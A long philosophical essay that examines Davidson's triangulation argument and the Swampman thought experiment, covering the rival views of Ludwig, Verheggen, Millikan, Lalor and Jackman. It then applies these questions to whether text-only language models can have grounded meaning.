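If locating an object takes two lines, perhaps one creature can supply both. Ludwig suggests that the creature could look at a table, turn away and look again, or walk round the table, or both see and touch it. Sight and touch use different nerves, but the causes of what the creature sees and what it feels meet at the table. This seems to solve the distance problem without a second creature.

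Davidson thought that only an observer could supply the standard of similarity, so he could ask what makes seeing the table and touching it responses of the same kind. But a creature that reaches for what it sees is already connecting sight with touch, and I don't think an observer has to notice that connection before it can guide the creature's hand.

Verheggen thinks a solitary creature can't settle which aspects of things matter, even if it responds to distant things, because it would always have the final say. In an example from the 2016 book, a creature returns to a bush where it used to find blackberries and finds none. It could conclude that this is the same bush, now empty, or that it has taken a wrong turn. On Verheggen's view, whichever conclusion it draws will count as right by its own standards. If two people disagreed about the bush, neither could settle the matter just by deciding.

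Ludwig replies that the consequences of a wrong decision often show that it was wrong. If the bush used to stand beside a stream and there is no stream here, the creature's preference for one conclusion won't produce a stream. The creature could explain this away by supposing that the stream had dried up, but two people could agree on the same false explanation. A partner is useful because they can disagree with what one thinks, but the streams and bushes one finds can also show that it is wrong. Verheggen would object that the creature must already have thoughts before anything can count against them. That is a serious objection, but it also raises the question of whether the two people must already have thoughts before they can correct each other.

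### Robin and Friday

Ludwig developed this question into an objection to the whole argument. The two blackberry pickers can negotiate about the bush only if they already have thoughts and understand that one of them may be wrong. If we can assume this about the pair, we should be able to assume it about a creature on its own. Without that assumption, we need an explanation of what two creatures' behaviour contains that one creature's behaviour lacks.

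To make the comparison fair, Ludwig imagines Robin, a physical duplicate of an ordinary person, who forms by chance from sand, seawater and coconuts on a desert island. Robin behaves exactly as the original would if stranded there, and appears to build a shelter, complain about an empty bush and spell out "HELP" in stones. She has never spoken to anyone. Davidson would also object that she has no past, but the comparison concerns only whether company would help. On another island, a duplicate like Robin eventually meets Friday, a duplicate of her original's best friend, and the two seem to argue about blackberries.

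One natural way to interpret Robin alone is to take her words and actions much as we would take those of the person she resembles. Suppose a radically different interpretation fits everything she does equally well. A believer in triangulation might say that her behaviour therefore isn't enough to give her definite thoughts. But Friday's behaviour before the meeting would then have a corresponding strange interpretation. Ludwig expects the two strange interpretations to fit together when the duplicates meet, just as the natural ones do. If he is right, interacting with each other doesn't remove the ambiguity in what they think.

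On this argument, if Robin's behaviour alone isn't enough for thought, adding Friday doesn't make it enough. If it is enough, then thought may require being able to talk to others, but it doesn't require having done so. Ludwig points out that Davidson could accept this and keep almost everything else he wanted to say. The weak point is the expectation that the strange interpretations would fit together, which Ludwig makes plausible but does not prove. A real conversation might reveal differences that didn't show in either duplicate's solitary behaviour.

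Verheggen thinks it is a mistake to watch Robin and the pair from outside and ask which behaviour supports more definite interpretations, because an observer who never interacts with them can't solve the aspect problem for either. In her view, we have to ask how things could look from the speaker's own point of view. She supposes for the sake of argument that the solitary creature has thoughts, but finds that she can't explain how it could get the idea of objectivity. Since thought requires that idea, she concludes that the creature has no thoughts. When she supposes that two speakers have thoughts, she can explain how they get the idea, so she lets that supposition stand.

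This is a legitimate form of argument, but it only works if the explanation succeeds for two speakers and fails for a solitary creature, and Ludwig denies this. The worry about circularity also remains. A review of *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that language and thought seem to require the idea of objectivity, which itself seems to require language and thought. Verheggen answers that this is a "rich and complex circle", in which meaning, thought, objectivity and conversation depend on each other. The reviewer replies that if the circle is too rich, the argument is lost. I think the reviewer is right, because several abilities might well arrive together in human beings without this showing that none of them could arise in a creature without a partner.

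### What an interpreter has to assume

Part of the disagreement is about method. In *Davidson*, Lepore and Ludwig trace nearly everything in Davidson's philosophy to the idea that we should understand thought and language from the position of someone interpreting another person. Davidson's conclusions depend on that position being basic, and not just a good place to gather evidence.

Davidson defended his approach by arguing that language is public by nature. Ludwig accepts that people can communicate only with words that others can understand, but he denies that every speaker must be understandable to every possible interpreter in every environment. He thinks it is enough for a language to work in its speakers' actual environment.

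The argument also assumes that something determines what each thought is about, and that we can specify it independently. Someone could instead hold that being about something is a basic feature of minds, with no further explanation. Ludwig argues that Davidson's defence of the assumption depends on the claim that thought requires language, and that the argument for this claim depends on the assumption. Verheggen responds that a philosopher who wants to understand meaning shouldn't give up too soon on explaining it. This is a good reason to look for an explanation, but not to believe that the explanation must involve a second person.

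### Seeing things without a partner

Tyler Burge, who helped extend externalism from words to thoughts, held that a creature's perceptions can be about distant objects even if the creature has no partner. As Davidson reports his view, a perceptual state represents what it normally comes from and applies to. If an animal's visual states regularly come from cows, its past dealings with cows fix what counts as normal, so it can see something as a cow and can sometimes be mistaken.

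Davidson agreed that normal causes matter, but asked which of them to choose. Cows cause these states, and so do the patterns of light that reach the eye from cows. Burge had said that describing content in terms of the light would be complicated in ways nobody had fully spelled out. "But complicated for whom?" Davidson asked. All the patterns of light have something in common, and only human beings find cows easier to group. Davidson thought Burge had left out the observer who does the grouping.

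A defender of Burge can answer that the animal groups the stimuli itself. As a dog walks round its bowl, the light reaching its eyes changes continually, yet the dog keeps treating the bowl as one thing in one place. The constant part of its behaviour corresponds to the bowl, not to any one pattern of light. Davidson would say that the patterns bowls produce also form a class. But we can describe that class only by mentioning bowls, which suggests that the bowl unifies it, whether or not anyone is watching.

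The argument from distance depends on whether some groupings are more natural than others independently of any observer. If they are, perception can be of distant objects without triangulation, and the argument fails. Davidson could still use the argument from error to deny that the dog has beliefs, because seeing a bowl doesn't by itself give the dog the idea of being wrong.

### Animals and infants

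Many people find the conclusion incredible because dogs and babies seem to think. Davidson discussed a particularly awkward case from the philosopher Donald Weiss. Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet, hatches on Earth and grows up with no contact with other creatures, while people watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of metal and can't hammer it into shape. He paces, sits still for 15 minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs.

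Davidson agreed that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs, but objected that Weiss had described the behaviour in words that already assumed a mind. The objection is fair, but it would be much stronger if Davidson had an independent way to tell surprise from being startled. The only clear sign he offered was language, so Arthur could never pass Davidson's test, however ingenious he became.

A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that rats and many other species form maps of their surroundings, and that animals can correct perceptual errors by recalibrating the information they started with. Verheggen replies that such abilities don't give an animal the fine distinctions between aspects that meaning requires. The reviewer observes that Davidson's argument doesn't depend on experience and so doesn't address what psychologists have claimed about concepts and perception. I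 think the rats show that a creature can correct errors without a language. Whether they also show that it has the *idea* of an error depends on how much having an idea requires.

Davidson thought we lack the words to describe what lies between no thought and thought in an infant's development. A mouse with suitable vocal cords could learn to say "cheese" without meaning anything by it, and he believed children's first words are like this too.

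Developmental psychologists study something close to his triangle, which they call joint attention. An infant and another person attend to the same thing, and each is aware that the other is doing so. In an experiment that Michael Scaife and Jerome Bruner published in 1975, an adult made eye contact with an infant and then turned to look to one side. About 30% of infants aged two to four months looked the same way at least once in two trials, and all those aged 11 to 14 months did. Following someone's gaze is only part of joint attention, because an infant can do it without knowing that the adult is looking at the same thing.

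In the early 1990s, Dare Baldwin ran experiments on how infants learn words. An adult looked at one toy and named it while the infant was attending to another. When asked for the named toy later, infants of about 18 months tended to choose the one the adult had been looking at, rather than the one they had been looking at themselves when they heard the word.

These results support part of Davidson's picture. Children use another person's response to work out which object a word refers to, and they begin to do this before they can say much. But the experiments can't show that thought requires a partner. Perhaps the infants already had thoughts about the toys and used the adult's gaze only to learn a name. To test necessity directly, someone would have to raise a child without any partner, which would be unethical, and then find out whether the child had thoughts. Davidson's supporters and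 critics would probably disagree about how to describe the child's behavior.

### A checklist for later cases

Five questions follow from the argument, and they apply to any creature or system:

1. Is there a common object, something in the world that helps to cause both parties' responses?
2. Are there two responders that each group things for themselves, in ways similar enough for each to recognise what the other is doing?
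3. Does each respond to the other's responses as well as to the object?
4. Can their responses come apart, and can they treat this as a sign that one of them is wrong?
5. Can they communicate in a language, so that they can say which aspect of the object they mean?

The monkeys react to the same object, an eagle, and to each other's calls. A monkey can call when there is no eagle, but Davidson saw no sign that the monkeys could judge such a call to be a mistake, and they have no language. A child learning the word "table" starts in much the same position and gradually acquires both language and the ability to judge that a word has been used mistakenly.

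A thinker doesn't have to meet all five conditions separately for every thought. Someone who has never seen a guanaco, a South American relative of the camel, can have beliefs about guanacos through words such as "animal", "llama" and "camel". Davidson required only that some of a thinker's words and thoughts go back to direct encounters with things. Someone who learned to speak among other people and was then shipwrecked alone would therefore still have thoughts. Ludwig's version would be more lenient, requiring only that a creature *could* take part in such exchanges, even if it never had.

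## Swampman, a perfect copy with no past

Davidson introduced Swampman, his best-known imaginary creature, in a 1986 lecture about how people know their own thoughts, published the next year as *Knowing One's Own Mind*. Swampman has other people around him but no past, unlike a castaway who learned to speak among others and is now alone.

Davidson is standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp. He seems to recognise Davidson's friends and to return their greetings in English. He moves into Davidson's house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, and no one can tell the difference.

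Davidson still thought that he and Swampman would differ. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and he can't remember Davidson's house. He can't mean what Davidson meant by "house", because he didn't learn the sound in circumstances that would give it that meaning, or any meaning. Davidson therefore couldn't see how Swampman could mean anything by the sounds he makes or have any thoughts.

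### What the copy lacks

These reasons are not equally strong. Leclerc (2005), in *Davidson's Externalism and Swampman's Troublesome Biography*, explains the failures of recognition and memory with Roderick Chisholm's idea of a rooted property, which a thing can have at one time only if it also exists at another. Nobody can be divorced, take a second holiday in the same town, or remember their father without having existed earlier. But someone who thinks Swampman has thoughts can agree that he remembers nothing, and say that he has many false memories. So these failures don't show that he has no mind.

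The argument therefore depends on the word "house". Davidson denied it a meaning because of a general principle about how words connect with things. If sightings of the moon, and nothing else, cause someone to accept a sentence, it probably means something like "there's the moon". Not every word needs a direct connection of this kind, but Davidson held that all thought and language must rest on some of them, and that they are historical. He insisted of his case for this, "No science fiction or thought experiments are required." But the Swampman story can still count against him, because it describes a consequence of his principle, and if the consequence is false, so is the principle.

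Retellings often leave out a footnote in which Davidson said he was not suggesting that an accidental or artificial object couldn't think. He wrote that Swampman "simply needs time in which to acquire a causal history", after which we could properly say that he thinks about things. Davidson objected to Swampman's lack of a past rather than his strange origin, as he had with the machine.

But the footnote is hard to reconcile with the complaint that Swampman never learned the word "house". A year later he still won't have learned it, since he could use it perfectly from the start. He will only have used it around houses. Davidson can allow this, because he says elsewhere in the essay that the circumstances in which we learned *and used* our words help fix what they mean. Use without learning must then be able to give words meaning, but Davidson doesn't say how much use it takes.

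Davidson apparently expressed regret over inventing Swampman, according to a note in Read and Allesøe's *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* (2019), which cites Kathrin Glüer's 2011 introduction to his work. He doesn't seem to have given up the view behind it. In comments published in 2001, which Leclerc quotes, he still placed a history of encounters with some of the things we talk about "at the heart" of his externalism.

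### Sunburn

Putnam had inferred from Twin Earth that meanings aren't in the head. Davidson agreed that the past helps determine what people mean, but he rejected that inference. He compared beliefs to sunburn, which is a condition of the skin even though nobody can be sunburned unless the sun exists. If something other than the sun put a person's skin in exactly the same condition, that person would not be sunburned. Similarly, a belief can be a state of the brain even though we classify it as a belief about houses partly because of what caused it. Two people can therefore match physically and still think different things.

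On this view, Swampman lacks only the past that would make it correct to describe his brain states as beliefs about houses.

Leclerc objects to the sunburn comparison because a thought is about something and skin isn't. That is true, but Davidson needed the comparison only to show that we can classify an inner state by its outer cause. Leclerc also argues that three claims can't all be true: that the two brains are alike, that the two minds differ, and that mental events are brain events. But these conflict only if matching brain events must be the same kind of mental event. Davidson denied this, just as he denied that matching patches of skin must both be sunburned. He would be in trouble if he thought the present state of the brain alone settles what a person thinks, but he didn't, and he counted the different causal histories of the two bodies as a physical difference between them.

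The comparison has a different weakness. Davidson coined the word "sunnishburn" for a condition exactly like sunburn except that the sun may or may not have caused it. An expert can recognise sunnishburn by looking. It presumably also hurts as much as sunburn, and it explains perfectly well why a patient winces when putting on a shirt. A believer in narrow content can say that Swampman has states that stand to thoughts as sunnishburn stands to sunburn, and that these states are all we need to explain what he does.

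Davidson thought this move was a mistake in the case of minds. He thought it came from an old picture of thinking as inspecting inner objects, which he wanted to get rid of. But someone could want the category just to explain behaviour, without thinking that anyone inspects anything. The sunburn case shows that a bodily state can be defined partly by its past, but whether belief is such a state is still open.

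### What a heart is for

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan described an accidental double in 1984, three years before Davidson published his. Like Davidson, she denied that the double would have any ideas, beliefs or hopes, but her reason was that it had the wrong evolutionary history. Millikan is one of the founders of teleosemantics, the family of theories on which a state's content depends on the function that selection or learning gave to the state, or to the mechanism that makes or uses it.

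The central notion is proper function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so pumping is the heart's proper function and thumping isn't. A heart that stops pumping still has that function, which is why we can say something is wrong with it.

*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor, 1998) uses a heart attack to show what this means for Swampman. A blood clot lodges in a man's coronary artery, and at that moment an accidental double of him forms nearby. Both grip their chests. The man's heart is malfunctioning, but according to teleosemantics nothing is wrong with the double, because no history has given the lump in its chest the function of pumping blood. On this view, we are tempted to call the lump a failing heart only because it looks like ours. Fred Dretske, who also defended such theories, made a similar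 point about an accidental double of a Toyota Tercel. If the original car's fuel gauge sticks, it is broken, but the matching part in the double is not, because nobody put it there to measure fuel.

The same reasoning applies to the brain. Suppose part of an animal's visual system exists because it helped the animal's ancestors detect the edges of objects. If a shadow sets it off, it has represented an edge where there is none, because detecting edges is what it is supposed to do. Swampman's brain would react to the shadow in the same way, but it isn't supposed to do anything. Lalor sets out the argument roughly like this:

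1. A state has content only if there is a standard by which it can be right or wrong.
2. No such standard applies to a thing that has neither ancestors nor a past.
3. So Swampman's states have no content.

This is bleaker than Davidson's view, because living longer wouldn't help Swampman. Davidson was concerned with Swampman's missing lifetime, whereas Millikan requires the evolutionary past as well. Lalor reports that Millikan and Karen Neander hold that learning can't start without perceptual abilities that evolution has given a function. Neander says that Swampman could at best "replica-learn" and end up with replica-beliefs.

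The second premise is the easier one to doubt. In 1976, Christopher Boorse imagined discovering that the lion species had come into existence all at once, by an extraordinary accident. He didn't think we would take back everything we say about what the parts of lions are for. A teleosemanticist can reply that, however the first lions arose, today's lions have had many generations of ancestors whose hearts kept them alive. But this reply doesn't cover the first lions, and it is at least odd to say that their hearts had no function while their grandchildren's hearts did.

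### Is the reaction to Swampman evidence?

Many people find it obvious that Swampman thinks. David Papineau and Millikan, according to Lalor, reply that they are offering an empirical theory of what beliefs are, not a definition of the word "belief", and that a reaction to an imaginary case can't refute such a theory. Likewise, imagining a clear, drinkable liquid with a different chemical make-up doesn't show that water isn't H2O.

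This is a fair defence, but it isn't evidence for the theory. Chemists could take samples of water apart, whereas we can't find out from actual creatures whether the organisation or the history matters, because all those with brains organised like ours evolved and grew up in the ordinary way. A theory that mentions only organisation fits the same facts.

Neander defended the historical view with the example of a swamp cow, something just like a cow but produced by lightning. Biologists classify animals by descent, so by their standards it isn't a cow, though we would be inclined to call it one. Neander thinks philosophers should not overrule them. If our first reaction is wrong about the cow, it may also be wrong about Swampman's thoughts.

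In *On Swampkinds* (1996), Millikan agrees about the biology but asks why anything should depend on how biologists use a word. She wanted to show that the dispute about Swampman is unlike one William James described, over whether some campers had gone round a squirrel. They had walked round a tree to get a better look at it, but it kept moving round the trunk so that it always faced them. They went round the squirrel in one sense and not in another, and there is nothing further to find out.

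Her argument concerns what she calls real kinds, groups in which it is no accident that we can learn about some members by studying others. A student can learn about sulphur from one sample because all samples share an inner structure. Dissecting one frog teaches the student about other frogs because frogs inherit copies of one another's genes, and their way of life weeds out most harmful changes. Human beings are a kind in the same way as frogs. Davidson and Swampman share an inner structure, as samples of sulphur do, so they form a kind of that sort, and we could learn from Swampman that Davidson speaks French with an accent. But no kind of either sort includes Swampman along with the rest of us.

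Human beings generally have a salivation reflex, so Davidson probably has one, and so his replica probably has one too. Millikan accepts this conclusion but says that it follows only by logic, because no process in nature keeps human beings and swamp people alike. Lightning could equally have produced a double of an elephant, a starfish, the Eiffel Tower or any other physical object. Swamp people differ from these other doubles only in that each happens to match a human being. A science that covered both swamp people and human beings would have to cover every physical object. If Swampman's brain could be eaten, being food would be as much its function as thinking.

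This is a good reason to say that human psychology, as the science of a particular species, doesn't cover Swampman. To conclude that he has no beliefs, Millikan must also hold that beliefs form a kind in the way frogs do. Her opponents think beliefs form a kind because of how they are organised and what they do, so creatures with different pasts could have them. She can answer that eyes evolved several times and each sort of eye still owes its function to selection. But this doesn't settle whether something that worked exactly like an eye, but had no past, would see.

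Others think the case is too strange to teach us anything. In a 1996 paper, Daniel Dennett asked whether a cow's offspring that matched a shark atom for atom would be a shark, and thought a biologist would take the question as a joke. But he wasn't hostile to externalism. Davidson's essay quotes him as saying that a believer must be richly informed about the world and intimately connected with it.

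Read and Allesøe go further and doubt that anyone can coherently describe Swampman. He forms in a different part of the swamp from Davidson, so everything his brain has registered about where he is and what he is looking at is wrong. They expect him to be deeply confused, perhaps permanently, rather than walk home and write articles. They consider the reply that he would be no worse off than someone who is knocked unconscious and wakes up a few yards away. Their answer is that he has had no time to move. It is hard to see why this matters, since his brain would be in the same state as that of someone who had been moved, and people recover from such surprises. The objection gives us a reason to ignore his first few seconds, but not the next year.

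### Thoughts from the first minute

Suppose that on his way out of the swamp Swampman comes to a flooded path, stops, and goes round by the road. We can explain this by saying that he wanted to get to the house, saw the water and believed the road would take him there. We can also predict what he would have done if the path had been dry or the road closed. A description of his nerves and muscles could explain the same movements, but that is true of everyone, and we don't usually conclude that people have no beliefs. His inner states track the path, the water and the road and guide his movements, exactly as Davidson's would have. If that is what beliefs are for, it seems perverse to say he has none because he has no past.

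Leclerc thinks this is a real difficulty for Davidson. If Swampman has no attitudes as he leaves the swamp, we need another explanation of his apparently sensible and creative behaviour, and Davidson doesn't provide one. In *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice*, Jackman calls the intuition that Swampman thinks "very robust". He supports this by arguing that it would be very difficult to insist that Swampman isn't responsible for what he does, rather than by citing a survey.

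Davidson's own method seems to favour Swampman too. A radical interpreter doesn't need to know how people learned their words, and she would succeed with Swampman exactly as she would have with Davidson. As Read and Allesøe explain, Lepore and Ludwig think the story therefore conflicts with the rest of Davidson's philosophy. Davidson could add a requirement about the past, but then he would have to give up his claim that the interpreter's standpoint is basic. Lepore and Ludwig would rather drop the story.

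It isn't clear why an interpreter who found out about the lightning should withdraw her interpretation, though Davidson might say she would. When we learn that the man who calls a passing animal a dog has met only cogs, we replace our interpretation with a better one. An interpreter who learns about the lightning has no better interpretation to turn to. As Jackman points out, having no causal history isn't the same as having a causal history with nothing.

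Jerry Fodor's theory, which Jackman quotes at length, supports this side of the argument. In Fodor's view, roughly, a thought is about whatever would cause it in nearby possible worlds, meaning situations only slightly different from the actual one. Water has never caused Swampman to say "water", but it would, so he means water by the word. Fodor thought the actual past determines only the objects of thoughts like "that one". A problem with his theory is that it implies someone moved to Twin Earth overnight would immediately start to mean something new by "water".

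### Which situations count?

Millikan has a reply to Fodor that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to Swampman. If Swampman's thoughts are about whatever would cause them, we have to say in which situations. We can't use only the encounters he will actually have, because he may never come across molybdenum in any form, and he may one day mistake his "wife's" sister for her in the garden and never find out.

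So we have to include situations that won't arise, and it is hard to decide which ones. We could disguise Davidson's wife so well that Swampman would never recognise her. Some of Davidson's less close friends may have lookalikes in Australia who could have lived in Berkeley instead. If Swampman could visit a testing ground for mechanical rabbits, the machines would cause his "rabbit" thoughts as reliably as rabbits do. If he is short-sighted, we must decide whether to include situations in which he wears glasses, and if we do, whether to include those in which he uses an electron microscope.

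The natural answer is to count only normal conditions, which requires saying what the conditions are normal for. Human eyes and brains can work both in an ordinary room and at a magicians' convention, but what is normal for a particular person's concepts depends on how that person acquired them. Millikan, for example, learned to tell beeches from elms at some distance in reasonable light. Swampman has had no training, so she concludes that his present dispositions alone place no limits on what he is thinking about.

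This is probably the best argument for requiring a history, but its conclusion seems too strong. A person's actual past also contains mistakes, tricks and bad light, so a historical theory has to say which episodes count too. Millikan admits that averaging over the past can't settle this, and relies on her wider theory of function. And some cases can be unclear without making all the others unclear. The Australian lookalikes might make it unclear which man Swampman is thinking of when he "remembers" a friend, but it is still clear that he is walking round the water on the path.

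### Keeping the causes and granting him thoughts

Lalor accepts that content needs a causal history but thinks a very short one is enough. If Swampman forms just as his original is about to wave away a fly, both men's hands will begin to move a moment later. Swampman will soon stop if there is no fly near him, but if there is one, he will follow it with his eyes, keep waving and mutter about it. Lalor holds that by then the states controlling Swampman's hand are about the fly, whether or not they were before.

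His reason is that the fly has begun to supply feedback, which helps keep the relevant structures in Swampman's brain working. Natural selection does something similar over generations, and learning does so over a lifetime. Lalor sees no reason why it couldn't also happen within a single act. Someone who rides a bicycle perfectly on the first attempt is still riding it. But if Swampman were moved from planet to planet too quickly to complete any act of perception, Lalor would say that he had no thoughts at all.

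On this view, Swampman acquires content a little at a time. He can think about beeches once he has asked a passer-by where to find one, and perhaps as soon as he starts looking for someone to ask. Lalor also thinks Swampman needs a community. If half the people in a city draw the boundary between blue and green differently from the other half, nothing makes Swampman's use of "blue" right or wrong until it is settled which half he belongs to.

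A stricter teleosemanticist will doubt that two seconds of waving can anchor Swampman to his environment. The structures in his brain would have survived those seconds with or without a fly. And feedback can count as success only for a system that already has a purpose, which Swampman was said to lack. Lalor replies that it is chauvinistic to treat evolution as the only process that can fit a creature to its surroundings. He concedes that the idea of anchoring is fuzzy.

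Jackman counts past use as one of several factors that determine what a speaker means. Years of applying a word to certain things outweigh the speaker's present dispositions, so a visitor to Twin Earth goes on meaning water by "water" for a while. Swampman has no past use to outweigh his dispositions, so what he will go on to apply "water" to can settle what he means now. Jackman points out that interpreters already rely on later use to interpret earlier remarks, because they assume that people generally keep meaning the same thing by a word.

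He also considers a copy of Davidson that forms on an uninhabited planet 20,000 years ago. The copy couldn't think about Berkeley, but it might still think about houses and toasters, since a toaster is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of.

Relying on the future is a problem because Swampman may not have one. If a second bolt of lightning kills him after his first sentence, he will never apply "water" to anything. Jackman could appeal instead to how we would expect Swampman to use the word. But that expectation rests on his present dispositions, and Millikan will ask again which situations we have in mind.

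### One second, one hour and one year

Suppose that after one second Swampman is looking at a tree, and his brain is in the state Davidson's was in when Davidson thought about the house. After an hour he has walked home, drunk a glass of water and talked to a neighbour about a car in the road. After a year he has lived in the house, seen Davidson's friends every week and published an article. None of these philosophers discussed these exact times, so the table applies their general views.

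| View | One second | One hour | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | No thoughts | Unclear | Thoughts about the house, water and the friends, but no memories from before the swamp |
| Millikan and Neander | No thoughts | No thoughts | No thoughts, only replicas of them |
| Lalor | At most a thought about the tree | Thoughts about the water, the car and the neighbour | Most of what Davidson could think about |
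| Jackman | Most of what Davidson thought, with doubts about named people | The same, with a little past use to take into account | The same, with past use now outweighing dispositions |
| Fodor | Most of what Davidson thought | The same | The same, plus whatever is new |
| Narrow content | All of Davidson's narrow content | The same, plus whatever is new | The same, plus whatever is new |

Davidson's entry for one hour is the hardest to settle. By then Swampman has interacted with a real car and discussed it with another person. Suppose he said it was the postman's, the neighbour disagreed, and he looked again and conceded. They appear to have responded to the same object and to each other, and to have settled a disagreement in a language. If triangulation requires only a present exchange, this one seems to qualify. But Davidson also thought that nothing can have just one belief, so Swampman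 can't acquire thoughts one at a time, starting with the car. He needs a large network of them, and presumably a history with enough things to support it. Davidson doesn't say how long that would take.

Vagueness alone is not an objection to Davidson's view. We can't say exactly when a man becomes bald, and Davidson was willing to treat thinking as a matter of degree, as it is in a growing child. But a child gradually learns to apply "house" to the right things, notice her mistakes and explain what she meant. Swampman could do all of this, or something indistinguishable from it, when he walked out of the swamp. Over the year he will learn news and meet people, but he won't get better at using the word "house". Davidson therefore needs to explain what Swampman gains from encountering his hundredth house that he didn't gain from his first.

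## A model trained on text alone

Unlike Swampman, who has a human brain but no past, a text-only model has nothing like a human brain but has a long training history, consisting entirely of text. Many chatbots now take images as well, but the text-only model is still the clearest case for asking whether training on sentences can connect a system to what the sentences are about.

### A dictionary and an octopus

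In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked his readers to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, in which every word is defined only by more Chinese characters. An adult who already speaks English might eventually work out some of the meanings, much as codebreakers do with dead languages, because she knows what people talk about and can make guesses. Someone with no first language would only ever find more meaningless shapes. The symbol grounding problem is the problem of how symbols could mean something to a system in the second learner's position, and not only to the people who read its output.

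Harnad proposed to solve the problem by connecting the most basic symbols to the senses, through stored traces of how things look or sound and through detectors, learned or innate, for the features that distinguish one category from another. Other symbols could then get their meaning by description. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" by looking can learn "zebra" from the words "striped horse" and recognise the first one she sees. So Harnad required only some words to have their own link to the senses.

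Harnad's target was the older kind of AI program, which applies explicit rules to symbols, and he hoped that neural networks would help connect those symbols to what they stand for. A language model is a neural network, but it receives only text. It converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and uses learned operations to turn these vectors into others. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that Harnad's problem therefore applies to vectors too.

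The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller presented the best-known version of the difficulty in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on neighbouring islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it becomes very good at predicting which signals follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. Bender and Koller expected it to give itself away when an islander asked about something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult, because it could not connect the words to coconuts.

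This prediction now looks wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, and an octopus cleverer than any model should do at least as well. They therefore change the story so that the islanders never notice the octopus. The remaining question is whether the octopus's messages mean anything apart from what the islanders read into them. Bender and Koller thought they don't, because they took meaning to be a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and the octopus doesn't intend to tell anyone about coconuts. Their view of meaning doesn't depend on their prediction about behaviour, just as Davidson's view of thought didn't depend on computers failing Turing's test.

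### What a sensor would supply

Suppose a machine with a camera spends a year in an orchard that nobody visits, and learns to print "apple" when an apple is in view. Its symbol now has the sensory link that Harnad wanted, and the machine has interacted with apples many times, but never alongside another creature responding to the same apples. According to Davidson, nothing determines whether the machine is responding to apples or to patterns on its own sensor, and it has no way to get the idea of being wrong.

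If the builder had installed a finished apple detector and switched the machine on this morning, the machine could still have a grounded symbol, since Harnad allowed innate detectors. Davidson would say that it fails both of his conditions, because it has no history of interacting with apples and no partner. It closely resembles a machine he imagined, which had sensors and a ready-made program for saying "That's a dog".

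Grounding can also apply to a single symbol, whereas Davidson's conditions are for having beliefs, and he thought that nothing could have just one belief. If someone showed that a model's word "dog" was connected to dogs in the right way, Davidson could accept the result and still deny that the model believed anything about dogs.

### From dogs to weights

A text-only model is not causally cut off from dogs:

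dogs → people see, hear and stroke them → people write about them → developers train a model on the writing → the model's weights change

If dogs had six legs, people would have written different sentences, and training would have produced different weights. Davidson required that thoughts about stars, squid or sawdust trace back causally, in some way, to samples of those things. Some of the model's states meet this requirement if it is taken literally. A printed encyclopedia also meets it but has no thoughts, so this sort of causal link cannot be enough for thought. It is harder to say whether it is the right sort of link to count at all.

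An indirect trace of a thing must be enough for people to think about it, or hardly anyone could have thoughts about Carthage. Most of us know squid mainly from books and films, and someone who has only read that squid have three hearts can still believe it. That belief goes back to zoologists who cut squid open. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière give the examples of quarks and ancient cities, which we know through instruments, diagrams, books and other people's testimony.

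But a person who reads about squid has seen animals and felt a heart beating. Davidson explained thoughts about guanacos in this way, through words that go back to direct encounters, and Harnad's zebra example works similarly. A text-only model has no such words. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that its complete dependence on human intermediaries makes it substantially different from the biological case. The reader's example shows that any one of a thinker's thoughts can trace back to its object indirectly, but it doesn't follow that all of them can.

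One might reply that no trace is direct, since light and nerves always come between a dog and a person's belief about it, and ask why a sentence should be a worse intermediary than light. Lenses and mirrors can mislead people, as false sentences can. A person can look again at a dog, but people also have beliefs about Carthage before the Romans destroyed it, and nobody can look at that again. It is hard to find a general reason why a trace that passes through other people should lose its connection to the object.

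A more specific problem is a new form of Davidson's problem of distance. The causal chain from dogs to a model's internal state has extra links near the end, and the last is the word itself. Any state that correlates with dogs correlates even more closely with the token "dog", so we need a reason to say that the state is about the animal and not the word. Davidson's reason was that an adult was looking at the same table as the child, but nobody looks at a dog together with a text-only model.

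### Five things called grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière found that researchers used "grounding" to mean at least five different connections. The table shows what each would mean for a system's inner representation of the word "dog".

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the representation to | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements | How these came to be about dogs |
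| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" | Which part of the world the whole network of words fits |
| Communicative | Another speaker's understanding of the word | How that speaker's understanding reaches dogs |
| Epistemic | Entries in a store of knowledge | What gives the entries their meaning |
| Referential | Dogs | Nothing further, if it can be had |

They conclude that reference is the kind of grounding at issue, because each of the other kinds connects one representation to another. *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* (Cojocariu, 2026) agrees on this point but argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

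The argument against Harnad is a little hasty. A stored image of a dog is one more representation, but in his proposal the image comes from a working sensor with a dog in front of it, so it is already linked to the dog. So the link through the sensor matters, and the stored image would not be enough without it.

The sensorigraph is an imaginary brain implant that records everything a person perceives and does from birth. In the thought experiment, developers collect the recordings of millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds from the seconds before. The network would connect the word "dog" with barking, fur and the movement of throwing a stick. Yet it would have learned from records of people's dealings with dogs, just as a language model does. If learning from records cuts a system off from the world, this network is cut off too. Coelho Mollo and Millière see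 the difference between this network and a language model as one of degree, since the recordings contain far more information about the world than text does.

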